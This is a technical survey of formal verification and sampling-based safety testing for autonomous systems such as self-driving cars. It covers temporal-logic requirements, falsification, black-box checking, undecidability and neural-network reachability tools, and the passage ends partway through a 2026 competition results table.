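# Formal Verification and Sampling-Based Testing of Autonomous Systems with Black-Box Components

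## What is being tested and what it means to verify it

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a ship that steers itself around traffic. One way to show that such a machine is safe is formal verification, which means building a mathematical model of the system and proving that the model meets a stated requirement for every allowed input. The other is to run the system many times, usually in a simulator, and look for runs that break the requirement. Simulation has become more common because these machines increasingly contain parts, especially neural networks, whose behaviour is very hard to capture in a model that a proof could use. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) sets out most of the vocabulary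 for simulation-based testing. Cyber-physical systems, which include cars, aircraft and robots, combine software and physical parts that interact over time.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an automatic emergency braking system for a simulated car, and published its safety case, the structured argument and evidence that it is safe enough, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. When the radar detects an object ahead, the software computes the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their present motion. If that time is below four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a neural network that detects pedestrians. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and hand-written rules reject physically implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the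 car brakes at full force.

All of this, including the networks, is the system under test. The road, the light and the pedestrian are part of the environment. A disturbance is anything in the environment that the tester may vary, such as the pedestrian's starting position, walking speed and crossing angle. The test space is the set of all disturbances and starting conditions that the tests may use. For SMIRK it is deliberately small: a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, a car doing at most 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. This space excludes pedestrians who hesitate halfway across, so tests drawn from it don't show how SMIRK handles them.

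*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) gives the pedestrian more freedom. In its simulated crosswalk, the tester sets six numbers at every time step: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity, also in two directions each. One of the paper's search methods needed 100 time steps to cover the scene, so a single run with one pedestrian takes 600 numbers, which makes searching for failures hard even in a scene this simple.

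Their car had no neural network. Its rule-based driver was built to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and it treated the nearest pedestrian in the road as that vehicle. The search program therefore chose the measurement errors, which counted as disturbances. In SMIRK, the network produces the errors, and a tester can cause them only by changing what the camera records. The boundary between system and environment needs to be settled early, because a collision that depends on an invented measurement error is weak evidence that the real detector would ever make that error.

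Each run leaves a trajectory, the record over time of the system's state or outputs: where car and pedestrian were, how fast they moved, when the brakes came on. Write x for the whole sequence of disturbances in a run, starting conditions included, and s for the trajectory. If the disturbances are the only thing that varies between runs, then

s = f(x),

where f stands for the simulator with the system under test inside it. The requirement, written ψ (the Greek letter psi), is the set of all acceptable trajectories. A run passes if f(x) ∈ ψ and fails if f(x) ∉ ψ. A failing x, together with the run it produces, is a counterexample.

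SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This requirement guards against two hazards. The car may miss a pedestrian, in which case the driver can still brake, or it may brake for a pedestrian who isn't there, which Borg and colleagues judged almost impossible for a driver to counteract. They also set requirements for the pedestrian detector alone, including a miss rate of at most 7% within 50 metres. Meeting that limit does not ensure that the car stops in time, because the effect of the misses depends on how they are distributed. At ten images per second, an isolated miss delays detection by a tenth of a second, but if the same number of misses occur in a row, the car can travel the whole braking distance before detecting the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues therefore set another requirement for sequences of five consecutive images. This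 still covers only the detector, whereas a ban on collisions applies to the car and pedestrian together, and Corso and colleagues conclude that testers have to run the combined system.

### White-box, gray-box and black-box access

What a tester can do depends on what they know about the system under test. With white-box access, they have its design as equations or a model in a formal language that they can analyze, so a proof may be possible. With black-box access, they can only choose inputs, run the system and record the outputs. Gray-box access lies in between. For example, a supplier might disclose the braking logic but not the internals of the pedestrian detector.

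Whether a system counts as a black box depends as much on the tester's position as on the system. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box when its model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and SMIRK shows how the second condition can arise. Borg and colleagues released its code and trained model, so anyone can read every weight in the detector. The weights determine how the detector classifies pixel values, but they contain no definition of a pedestrian against which to check the result. The network's size is also an obstacle. Analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but in 2020 Corso and colleagues considered networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for this. The limit changes as the tools improve.

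Secrecy is a more ordinary reason for a component to be a black box. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn et al., 2026) tests collision avoidance on ships by joining simulation models that may come from different companies. A supplier can compile a model into machine code so partners can run it without learning how it works.

The simulator may also be a black box. One search method that Koren and colleagues used could only reset the simulation, advance it by a step and check whether the run was over. Each step returned the probability of what had just happened and whether a collision had occurred, but not the simulator's internal state. This was enough because the chosen disturbances fixed every random element, so replaying the same sequence always led back to the same state. If a simulator has randomness that the tester cannot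 control, replaying a sequence may lead to a different state, and f(x) is no longer a single trajectory.

In a blog post summarising the survey, the Stanford AI Lab describes the choice between white-box and black-box methods as a trade-off between formal guarantees and scale. Black-box methods apply to almost any system that can be run, but they cannot show that no failure exists.

### Verification, validation and falsification

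With X for the test space, the difference between proving and testing comes down to a few symbols:

- Formal verification: prove that f(x) ∈ ψ for every x in X.
- Testing: check that f(x) ∈ ψ for each x in a finite sample from X.
- Falsification: search for one x in X such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

One run with a collision refutes the claim that the car always stops, but ten thousand runs in which it stops do not prove it, because X contains infinitely many pedestrian walks. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that common falsification methods usually cover only a limited portion of the failures, so an engineer who fixes one counterexample still does not know how many failures remain.

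Validation differs from all of these. In the usual engineering sense, verification checks whether a system meets its requirements, and validation checks whether it serves its purpose where people will use it. A car could provably brake for every pedestrian who walks at constant speed and still fail validation, because real pedestrians stop, turn back and run. Corso and colleagues use the term "safety validation" because they study full prototypes in simulated operating conditions. They count a system as safe if no failure appears after adequate exploration of the disturbances, or if the estimated failure probability is below an acceptable threshold. This is a decision rule, and most of the difficulty is in deciding how much exploration is adequate and what failure probability is acceptable.

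"Verification" has more than one meaning, so readers of a safety case should check which one is intended. In the process that Borg and colleagues describe for the automotive standard ISO 21448 (SOTIF), verification covers hazardous scenarios that the developers already know about, and validation searches for unknown ones. Both can consist entirely of tests. SMIRK's "verification results" are test results, because its developers considered testing far more mature than proof for that kind of network. A claim of formal verification is much stronger, but it holds only for the model and the requirement used in the proof.

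### What one run can refute

Some requirements are open to refutation by a single finite run and others are not. The distinction goes by the names safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness its formal definition. Informally, a safety requirement forbids some bad thing and a liveness requirement demands that some good thing eventually happen. Formally, ψ is a safety requirement if every trajectory outside ψ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

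if s ∉ ψ, then there is a time t such that every trajectory that agrees with s up to t is also ∉ ψ.

"The car never hits the pedestrian" is a safety requirement. Once they have collided, nothing later in the run can undo the violation, so a recording up to the impact is enough to prove it. Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls such a beginning of a run a bad prefix.

"The car eventually drives on after the pedestrian has crossed" is a liveness requirement. If a simulation stops after 60 seconds with the car still waiting, it doesn't show a violation, because the car might have driven on a second later. A longer simulation has the same problem, since any finite run can be continued in some way that meets a liveness requirement. Showing a violation therefore takes an argument about the system, for example that it has entered a loop it cannot leave.

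The practical remedy is to add a deadline. "The car drives on within ten seconds of the pedestrian's leaving the road" has a bad prefix, a recording in which the car still has not moved ten seconds after the pedestrian left the road. This makes it a safety requirement in the technical sense, even though breaking it hurts nobody. Testers need such requirements alongside the ban on collisions, because a car that never moves satisfies the ban.

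Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for writing requirements of this sort without ambiguity. The one in most common use for cyber-physical systems is signal temporal logic (STL), whose formulas make statements about measured quantities over time. Its building blocks are comparisons such as "speed is below 10 m/s", which engineers join with "and", "or" and "not" and with three words about time:

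- "Always" means that the condition holds at every moment from now on, or at every moment of a stated interval. Corso and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same time.
- "Eventually" means that the condition holds at one moment at least. With an interval it becomes a deadline: at some point in the next 100 seconds, the vehicle is less than 10 feet from its goal.
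- "Until" joins two conditions. The first has to hold up to the moment when the second becomes true, as in "the car stands still until the pedestrian has left the lane".

The standard meaning of "until" requires the second condition to come true at some point, which is why Alpern and Schneider use it as their example of a requirement that is part safety and part liveness. If the pedestrian is still in the lane when the recording ends, the formula counts as unmet on that recording, even though the car did nothing wrong.

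The words can also be nested, as in "Always, if the time to collision with a pedestrian is below four seconds, then eventually, within half a second, the brakes are on," which is close to one half of SMIRK's requirement. The half-second is made up for this example, but someone has to supply a figure like it, because a program can't check "imminent" or "commence" until they are defined with numbers. Once they are, a program can also compute how widely a run met or missed the formula.

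### The three testing tasks

Corso and colleagues divide black-box testing into three tasks. Falsification, the simplest to state, is to

find x such that f(x) ∉ ψ.

Falsification looks for any counterexample, however far-fetched. In the crosswalk scene, which *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) reuses, the car stops and the pedestrian crosses safely when there are no disturbances. The task is to find a combination of movement and measurement error that ends in a collision. Koren and colleagues found several, in which the car hit people who moved quickly off the kerb because its rule was to ignore anyone not yet in the road. Falsification is most useful when, as here, the counterexample leads an engineer to a particular rule that needs changing.

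Most-likely failure analysis adds a probability model p(x), which expresses how likely each sequence of disturbances is in real operation, and tries to

maximise p(x) subject to f(x) ∉ ψ.

Two failures of the same system can differ greatly in likelihood. *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a left turn across the path of an oncoming car. At each time step the oncoming car had a 0.976 probability of driving normally, 0.01 of a medium slowdown and 0.001 of a major one. Over runs of equal length, a collision that needs a single medium slowdown is nearly ten million times as likely as one that needs three major slowdowns. An engineer with time to fix only one of them would want to know which is more likely.

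Failure probability estimation is the task of computing

P_fail = E( 1{ f(x) ∉ ψ } ),

where the expression in braces counts 1 for a failing run and 0 for a passing one, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p. P_fail is thus the share of runs that would fail in the long run if the disturbances occurred as often as p assumes. It is the figure a regulator is likely to care about, and the most likely failure is no substitute for it, because a great many individually unlikely failures can add up to a large total. Industry already works on it. Practitioners consulted for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, noted that they use techniques of this type, and named the high number of dimensions in a traffic scenario as a key limitation.

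Falsification does not need p, but the results of the other two tasks, however precise, are only as good as the model behind p. Koren and colleagues assumed that the pedestrian holds course on average. They acknowledged that the real distribution could depend on where the vehicle is and whether the pedestrian is paying attention. A different assumption could change both the most likely collision and the failure probability, even if the car stayed the same.

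### The order of the work

Corso and colleagues list four steps: define the requirement, choose a function to guide the search, choose an algorithm, and run it until it finds a counterexample or has covered the test space well enough. A tester who has to defend a decision about a real vehicle needs to do more, both before and after these steps. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, covers sampling before formal methods. In practice there is good reason to ask first whether a proof is possible, because a proof makes it unnecessary to sample the same model against the same requirement.

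1. Decide whether a proof is within reach for the whole system or for some part of it, and prove what the tools can handle.
2. Write the requirement in temporal logic and turn it into a robustness score, a number that is positive when a run meets the requirement and negative when it violates it.
3. Fix the test space and search it for counterexamples, with as few simulations as possible.
4. Measure coverage, meaning how much of the test space the runs so far represent, and decide when to stop.
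5. If every test has passed, work out what that result proves about the failure probability and under which assumptions.
6. Where failures are too rare for ordinary sampling, estimate their probability with methods that provoke them more often and then correct for having done so.
7. Compare the simulator with the real vehicle on the road, and decide on deployment in the light of how well the two agree.

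## Why a proof can be out of reach

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to formal verification: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to verify. A verification program uses them to check whether the system satisfies the property, and usually produces a counterexample if it doesn't. The program also has to finish in a practical amount of time. Chip designers routinely meet these conditions because they have the circuit in a formal language and know exactly how it connects to its surroundings. For a self-driving car, any of the conditions can fail, and a practitioner needs to know which one failed to choose the right remedy.

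### No model of the system

Suppose a tester has run a black box f on N inputs and every run has passed. For any other input x′ in the test space X, there is a possible system f′ that produces the same trajectories as f on all N inputs but violates the requirement on x′. The test results are identical for the two systems, so no rule based only on those results can declare f safe without also declaring f′ safe. This remains true if the tester chooses each input based on earlier results, because f′ would have led to the same choices. To rule out every such f′ from test results alone, the tester would have to run every input in X, which is impossible when X is infinite.

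Peleska (2008) calls a version of this the time-bomb problem, in which a system may behave properly for an unknown number of execution loops and then fail. A software counter that overflows after some weeks of operation would cause this.

A tester can calculate how many tests a proof would take for a machine with finitely many states and inputs. *Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) uses the example of a combination lock, which goes back to the 1950s. A lock that accepts the digits 0 to 9 and has an eight-digit code has nine states, one for the start and one for each correct digit so far. The right digit moves the lock forward one state, and a wrong digit sends it back to the start. In the ninth state the machine jams and accepts no further input, which is the failure the tester is looking for. There are 10⁸ (100 million) possible codes.

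Until someone enters the full code, this lock behaves exactly like a harmless machine that accepts every digit forever. A tester who has entered fewer than 100 million digits has missed at least one eight-digit sequence, and the black box could be the lock with that code. At ten digits a second, ruling out a jam therefore takes at least 115 days, and each extra digit in the code multiplies the time by ten.

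The lock is so small that a computer given its state diagram can settle the question in about 180 elementary steps (ten inputs times nine states times two states for the requirement). Even without the diagram, a failure is easy to confirm. Someone who guesses the code needs eight digits to reach the jam and at most ten more to check that no input works. Searching for a counterexample can therefore be worthwhile even when proving that none exists is hopeless.

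Engineers often build logic like the combination lock's into safety software on purpose, such as a monitor that acts only after several bad readings in a row. Peled and colleagues call the lock a pathological worst case, and they prove that in almost all randomly generated machines a test of moderate length finds an error if there is one, but engineers do not generate software at random. A tester may still assume that the system contains no lock-like logic, or that its output changes only gradually as its input changes. Either assumption limits how many tests are necessary, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption, which has to be justified in the safety case.

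### When the number of states is known

Black-box checking, the method that Peled and colleagues introduced, shows how much a single assumption can buy. The tester still cannot see inside the system but knows that it has at most n states. The tester also knows all the possible inputs, can always reset the system to its starting state, and can rely on it to respond to the same inputs in the same way. The method then works as follows:

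1. Run input sequences on the black box and build a state diagram that agrees with all the replies.
2. Check the diagram against the requirement by model checking, a form of verification that explores every state of a model.
3. If the diagram violates the requirement, run the counterexample on the black box. If the black box fails too, the failure is real and the work is over. If it passes, the diagram was wrong, so correct it and check again.
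4. If the diagram meets the requirement, test systematically for any difference between it and the black box, allowing the black box more and more states, up to n. A difference leads back to step 1. If there is none, the requirement holds.

The result is a proof, obtained from a finite number of tests. Most of the work is in the last step. In the lecture *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, Yannakakis (2006) describes the added work as a factor of dᵏ, where d is the number of inputs and k is the number of states the black box might have beyond those in the diagram. With ten inputs and a nine-state diagram, the final check is a million times longer if the black box is guaranteed to have at most 15 states than if it is guaranteed to have at most nine.

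A bound n can therefore be valid but too large to use. For example, a controller with one kilobyte of memory has at most 2⁸¹⁹² memory states, far too many for any test. Peled and colleagues suggest estimating the complexity of the control logic that matters for the requirement, which may be much smaller than the whole system, but the proof fails if that estimate is too low. Without any bound, the tester can run the method for as long as time permits. Any error the method finds is real. If it finds none, either the system is correct, or both the system and its shortest counterexample exceed a size that depends on the time spent.

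Shijubo, Waga and Suenaga (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications*, applied the method to a simulated automatic transmission and made the checking up to 66% faster. Their version of the last step generates many inputs and, if none of them reveals a difference, treats the diagram and the system as equivalent. This is reasonable for finding faults, but it means that a verdict of "satisfied" is presumed, not proved. To judge a claim that black-box checking has "verified" a component, a reader needs to know what bound on the number of states the tester used and who justified that bound.

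Knowing even some of a system's components makes it easier to check. *Grey-Box Checking* (2006) considers systems that are partly known to the tester. If the tester can run the unknown parts separately, the amount of work does not depend on the size of the known parts. If everything has to run together, the work is still less than for a system whose components are all unknown, by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the known part. A manufacturer should therefore ask a supplier for the braking logic even if it can't get the detector.

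### No method that always finishes

A proof can be out of reach even when the tester has the complete equations. A car's software switches between modes such as cruising and braking, and within each mode quantities such as speed change continuously. A hybrid automaton models both, using a finite set of modes, rules for how each variable changes in each mode, and conditions for jumping between modes. The reachability problem is to decide whether any run leads from the starting states to a given state, such as a collision. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) proved in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer for every hybrid automaton. It remains undecidable even if every variable is an ordinary clock except for one stopwatch, which the automaton can pause.

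The proof turns computer programs into hybrid automata. It starts from the two-counter machine, a minimal computer with two whole-number counters and instructions to add one, subtract one, and jump to another line if a counter is not zero. Mitra's teaching slides, *Reachability analysis*, give a seven-line program that multiplies two by three. The program sets one counter to 2, then repeatedly adds 3 to the other and subtracts 1 from the first until the first reaches zero. In 1967 Marvin Minsky published a proof that no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

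Henzinger and colleagues store each counter in a clock. In the stopwatch version of the proof, a counter value of u becomes a clock reading of 2¹⁻ᵘ, so 0 becomes 2, 1 becomes 1, 2 becomes ½, and 6 becomes 1/32. To subtract one from the counter, the automaton must double the clock reading. Time runs in rounds of four units, and each clock goes back to zero when it reaches four. A clock that reads x at the start of a round reaches four when x units of the round are left, so a stopwatch that runs only from that moment until the end of the round gains x. After two rounds the stopwatch reads 2x, and the automaton copies this value back to the clock. To add one to the counter, the automaton guesses a value for half the reading, doubles it in the same way, and continues only if the result matches the original reading.

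With these parts, the automaton can simulate any two-counter program, and it reaches a chosen state if and only if the program halts. An algorithm that decides reachability would therefore also decide whether any two-counter program halts, which no algorithm can do.

The construction needs perfect timing, which no physical clock provides. For example, a counter value of 40 corresponds to a reading of about two trillionths of a time unit. The theorem rules out a program that gives a correct answer for every model of this kind, but it does not show that any particular car is beyond proof. Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues (2024), in *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, infer from undecidability that this type of verification is limited to relatively simple or constrained systems. This is a fair description of practice, but it does not follow from the theorem alone,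 because a complicated model can still have a short proof.

The standard verification procedure computes the states that the model can reach in one step, then in two, and so on. It stops if it reaches an unsafe state or if a step adds no new states. If neither happens, it runs forever, and the user has no general way to tell this from a run that would finish in another hour.

One way to get an answer is to restrict the model. Henzinger and colleagues found a class of models for which an algorithm always works. The class allows rules like those in their water tank example, where the level falls at 2 to 4 centimetres a second or rises at 1 to 3, depending on a valve. A model in this class may never compare two variables, and it must assign a variable a new value whenever that variable's permitted rates change. Vehicle models usually break the second condition, because a car starts braking from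 the speed it already had.

Another way is to limit the length of the run. If the software acts ten times a second and the requirement covers 60 seconds, there are 600 control steps. For models with simple rates like those of the tank, the procedure can compute each step and stop after the last one. The answer holds only for those 60 seconds, which may be enough for a requirement with a deadline.

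Over-approximation is the most widely useful remedy. The tool replaces the exact reachable set, which contains all states the system can reach, with a larger set that is easier to compute. If the larger set contains no collision, the model is safe. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the collision may lie in the part that the tool added. Henzinger and colleagues note that models with simple ranges of rates, like the tank, can enclose much more general motion as closely as the user wants.

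### Too many cases to compute

An algorithm that always finishes may still take longer than anyone can wait. The best-known example concerns neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, z. If z is positive, the unit is on and outputs z. Otherwise, it is off and outputs zero.

If every unit is fixed as on or off, the whole network is a linear function, and checking a linear requirement is routine. But each unit has two possible settings, so n units give up to 2ⁿ cases. Ten units give up to 1,024 cases, and the 300-unit networks in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

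A cleverer method might avoid going through the cases, but Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which makes a method that is fast on every network very unlikely. Their proof translates a classic logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the task is to find out whether all of the conditions can hold together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit is then enough to check a condition on the statements q₁, q₂ and q₃:

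y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)).

If all three are 0, y is 0. If at least one is 1, the maximum is 0 and y is 1. To use the opposite of a statement, the network computes 1 − q. The last unit adds up the results for all the conditions, and the verifier must determine whether this total can equal the number of conditions. The total can reach that number exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A few extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A program that quickly verified every ReLU network would therefore quickly solve every 3-SAT puzzle and many other problems for which no fast general method is known.

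This result also concerns the worst case. Katz and colleagues' algorithm, Reluplex, starts by allowing a unit's output not to match its input. It finds values that satisfy the linear part of the problem, repairs the units that do not fit, and splits a unit into an "on" case and an "off" case only if repeated repairs fail, so many units are never split. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), on verifying the type of network common in image recognition, also notes that splits are often unnecessary. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to prove several properties of networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. For example, one network always outputs "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is between 12,000 and 62,000 feet away, within stated limits on angles and speeds.

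A practitioner can estimate the difficulty in advance. Simple arithmetic on upper and lower bounds identifies many of the units that must stay on or stay off for every input in the requirement's range. Only the other units can require separate cases, so if 12 units out of 300 remain undecided, there are at most 2^12 = 4,096 cases. The number tends to rise as the input range widens, so a tool may finish for a small region and time out for a larger one. A timeout is not evidence for or against safety. The limits of current tools have to be measured, and those limits have changed a good deal since 2017.

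### No definition of a pedestrian

The ACAS Xu networks receive a few numbers with clear meanings, such as the distance to another aircraft, but a camera network receives pixels, and it may be impossible to write down the property to be proved. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) try to formalise the requirement that a network detect all pedestrians in any image, whatever the weather or camera angle. This needs a description of the set of all images that contain pedestrians. No exact description exists, because a program that could tell without error whether an image belongs to the set would already be a perfect pedestrian detector.

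*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) considers defining a pedestrian by legs, torso, arms and head, but points out that these parts are just as impossible to specify in terms of pixels as the pedestrian is. The paper calls this the grounding problem.

Researchers can state some properties of image networks exactly. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network to give the same answer for every image that differs from a given image by at most a small amount ε. This can be worth proving, but it covers only images close to the given one and does not require the network to detect pedestrians. If the network misses a pedestrian in the original image, a proof of robustness shows that it also misses the pedestrian in every image within ε of it.

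Practitioners can check the scope of a claimed proof by asking which inputs "for every input" includes. A proof for "every image within ε of these 500 photographs" covers those neighbourhoods, but a requirement about "every realistic image" has no formal meaning yet.

Seshia and colleagues propose specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead of the detector. The requirement "keep at least this distance from every object" is easy to write as a formula and does not refer to pixels. The toolkit *VERIFAI* (2019) likewise analyses perception components inside the full system. This largely solves the problem for testing, because the simulator's state includes the pedestrian's position. A proof still needs a model of how that position affects the pixels the detector receives, so the difficulty moves from writing the requirement to modelling the environment.

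Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept this and make the simulator part of the theorem. Let c be a scene description that lists, among other things, where the pedestrians are. Let g be the program that draws the scene and h the network that looks at the picture. The property to prove is then

Φ(c, h(g(c))) for every scene c,

where Φ can refer to the pedestrians directly, since c contains their positions. The team proved a property of this kind for a toy network that imitates the perception unit of a car. A proof of this sort covers every scene that the simulator could ever draw, including those that nobody has tested. In this theorem, however, a pedestrian is whatever the simulator draws as one, so the proof applies to real streets only as far as the drawings resemble them.

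### No model of the road

Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic. The traditional remedy is a model that allows more behaviour than is really possible, but for traffic this tends to produce so many false alarms that the results are useless. If a simulated pedestrian may do anything, the model includes pedestrians who jump out a metre in front of the car, and no car can be proved safe. A model as narrow as SMIRK's test space makes a proof easier but leaves out pedestrians who hesitate.

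Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, identify three assumptions behind typical proofs about such systems:

- The system knows the relevant facts about the world as numbers, for example the positions of all obstacles, at least to within some error.
- The designer knows what every agent might decide to do in each state. The model may leave several options open, but it must not omit any.
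- The designer knows the physics well enough to predict how each action affects quantities such as position and speed.

They illustrate such a proof with a car that approaches a stop sign. Let d be the distance to the sign, v the speed, b the braking power, A the maximum acceleration, and ε the time between two decisions. The car may always brake, but it may accelerate only if

2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

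The condition ensures that the car could still stop in time after accelerating for one whole interval. If the car starts far enough away to stop, a theorem prover can show that the car never passes the sign, no matter how many decisions it makes.

An example shows how much this depends on the assumptions. At 10 m/s, with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and decisions every tenth of a second, the car may accelerate if the sign is at least 11.4 metres away. If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres to stop, so the rule permits it to accelerate when it is already too late to brake. The proof is valid, but its value for b is wrong. Perception errors can also undermine it. In a real car the distance comes from a camera, and if the camera places the sign three metres too far away, the proof allows the car to stop up to three metres past it. If the obstacle is a pedestrian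 rather than a sign, the proof also needs a complete account of what the pedestrian might do.

Fulton and colleagues nevertheless think it is too early to give up on proof. They argue that if the evidence is purely statistical, even a slight change to the software means certifying the whole system again. Their system, FOSSIL, finds the relevant objects in an image by comparing it with stored templates, then blocks any action that would violate a proved rule. They demonstrated it on the Atari game Road Runner, where objects look much the same every time, and they acknowledge that FOSSIL does not establish that the matching is reliable. A later version learned the effects of its actions by observation, which gave far better rules than the designers' prior assumptions had. These experiments were exploratory.

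Seshia and colleagues suggest a remedy that fits existing cars more easily. The designer looks for assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for the proof and that the car can monitor while driving. The designer then proves that the car keeps its distance as long as these assumptions hold, and the car can slow down or hand over control when one fails. Someone judging a proof can ask for the list of assumptions and what on the vehicle would detect a violation of each.

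### Whether AI theorem provers change this

AI systems now prove major open conjectures in mathematics, sometimes with a formal version that a computer can check. Whether they can prove that a car is safe depends on what is missing from the proof.

AI should help a great deal if the obstacle is the labour of proof. The creative step in many safety proofs is finding an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, stays true after every step, and rules out the accident. For the stop sign, v² ≤ 2bd is an invariant. Finding one for a realistic vehicle can take an expert a long time, but a program can check it mechanically, so nobody has to trust the AI that proposed it. Undecidability applies to AI as it does to any other program, but it rules out only a method that settles every case. An AI, like a human mathematician, may settle a particular case on which the standard procedure would run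 forever. It may also find a simplification that reduces 2³⁰⁰ cases to a few thousand for a particular network, even though no known method does so for every network.

Better reasoning alone does not help if there is no model of the system. The combination-lock argument depends on what the tester has observed, not on how intelligent the tester is. After 99 million digits without a jam, an AI has no more grounds than a person for ruling out the remaining codes. An AI could, however, reconstruct a readable program from the machine code that a supplier delivers. That program would serve as a model, so the component would no longer be a black box and a proof would become possible.

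A proof can also be out of reach because the requirement has no exact statement. "Detects every pedestrian" has none, unlike a famous conjecture, whose statement mathematicians often agreed on decades before anyone could prove it. An AI can draft an exact version, and a proof checker can confirm that the network satisfies the draft, but neither step shows that the draft covers everyone a driver would recognise as a pedestrian. The environment model raises the same issue, since engineers can only learn how well tyres grip a wet road by measuring it.

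Progress in AI also makes verification harder. In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) describe how learned controllers are becoming capable enough for robots to work beside people in unstructured surroundings, with open-ended goals, for example as household assistants. They warn that the complexity behind these abilities also appears to limit confidence in the robots. Listing everything such a robot might encounter and everything it must never do is much harder than for a car on a single-lane road.

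## What verification tools can prove in 2026

Two yearly competitions give a good picture of what verification tools can do. In VNN-COMP, the tools analyse neural networks in isolation. In the neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, a network controls a simulated machine, such as a car or a quadrotor, and the tools must prove properties of the machine's motion. The ARCH-COMP task is much harder and closer to what a safety case needs.

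### Enclosing every run at once

Reachability analysis is the main technique for proving properties of a system controlled by a neural network. It over-approximates the set of states the system can reach, one control step at a time, accounting for every output the network could give.

One ARCH-COMP benchmark is an adaptive cruise control. A car follows another car, which suddenly slows down. Ten times a second, a network with five layers of 20 neurons receives five numbers, including the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and outputs an acceleration. The gap starts at 79 to 100 metres, and the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds. A tool proves this in the following steps:

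1. Enclose all the starting states in one set.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output that hold for every state in the set.
3. Use the equations of motion to enclose every state the cars can be in during the next tenth of a second, for any output within those bounds.
4. Check that the whole enclosure meets the requirement.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the states at the end of that interval, 50 times in all.
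6. If the enclosure grows too loose to pass the check, split the starting set into smaller pieces and run the analysis on each.

In step 2, the tool approximates the network's ReLU units. Suppose a unit's input z can be anything from −1 to 3, so the unit could be on or off. The tool encloses its output, max(0, z), between straight lines, for example 0 below and 0.75(z + 1) above, instead of treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. At z = 0, the upper line gives 0.75, although the unit outputs 0. This approximation keeps the calculation fast, but each undecided unit loosens the bounds a little.

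A worse kind of slack arises if the tool doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a car is x metres from the centre of its lane, the network outputs u = −x, and the car moves sideways by u/2 in each step, so its offset halves every time. If x starts between −1 and 1 and the tool stores only ranges, it computes a range of −1 to 1 for u and −1.5 to 1.5 for the new offset. After ten steps, its enclosure reaches almost 58 metres to each side, while the real car is within a millimetre of the centre.

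A tool avoids this by storing x and u as formulas in a shared unknown. With x = a and u = −a, the new offset is a − a/2 = a/2, which is exact. Real tools use richer versions of this idea, such as zonotopes (a centre point plus a list of directions, each with its own unknown multiplier) and Taylor models (polynomials with an error margin). These still lose precision on curved motion, and the loss can build up with each step.

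Splitting recovers precision because the bounds are tighter on smaller sets, but the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of variables the tool splits.

### Results for controlled machines

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same hardware. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to complete a proof on some of the benchmarks, with a dash where no result is listed.

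| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, standard training | 412 | 135 | undecided | – |
| Navigation, robust training | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | undecided | 67 | 825 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | undecided | – | undecided | – |
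| Cart-pole | 227 (smaller starting set) | undecided | – | – |

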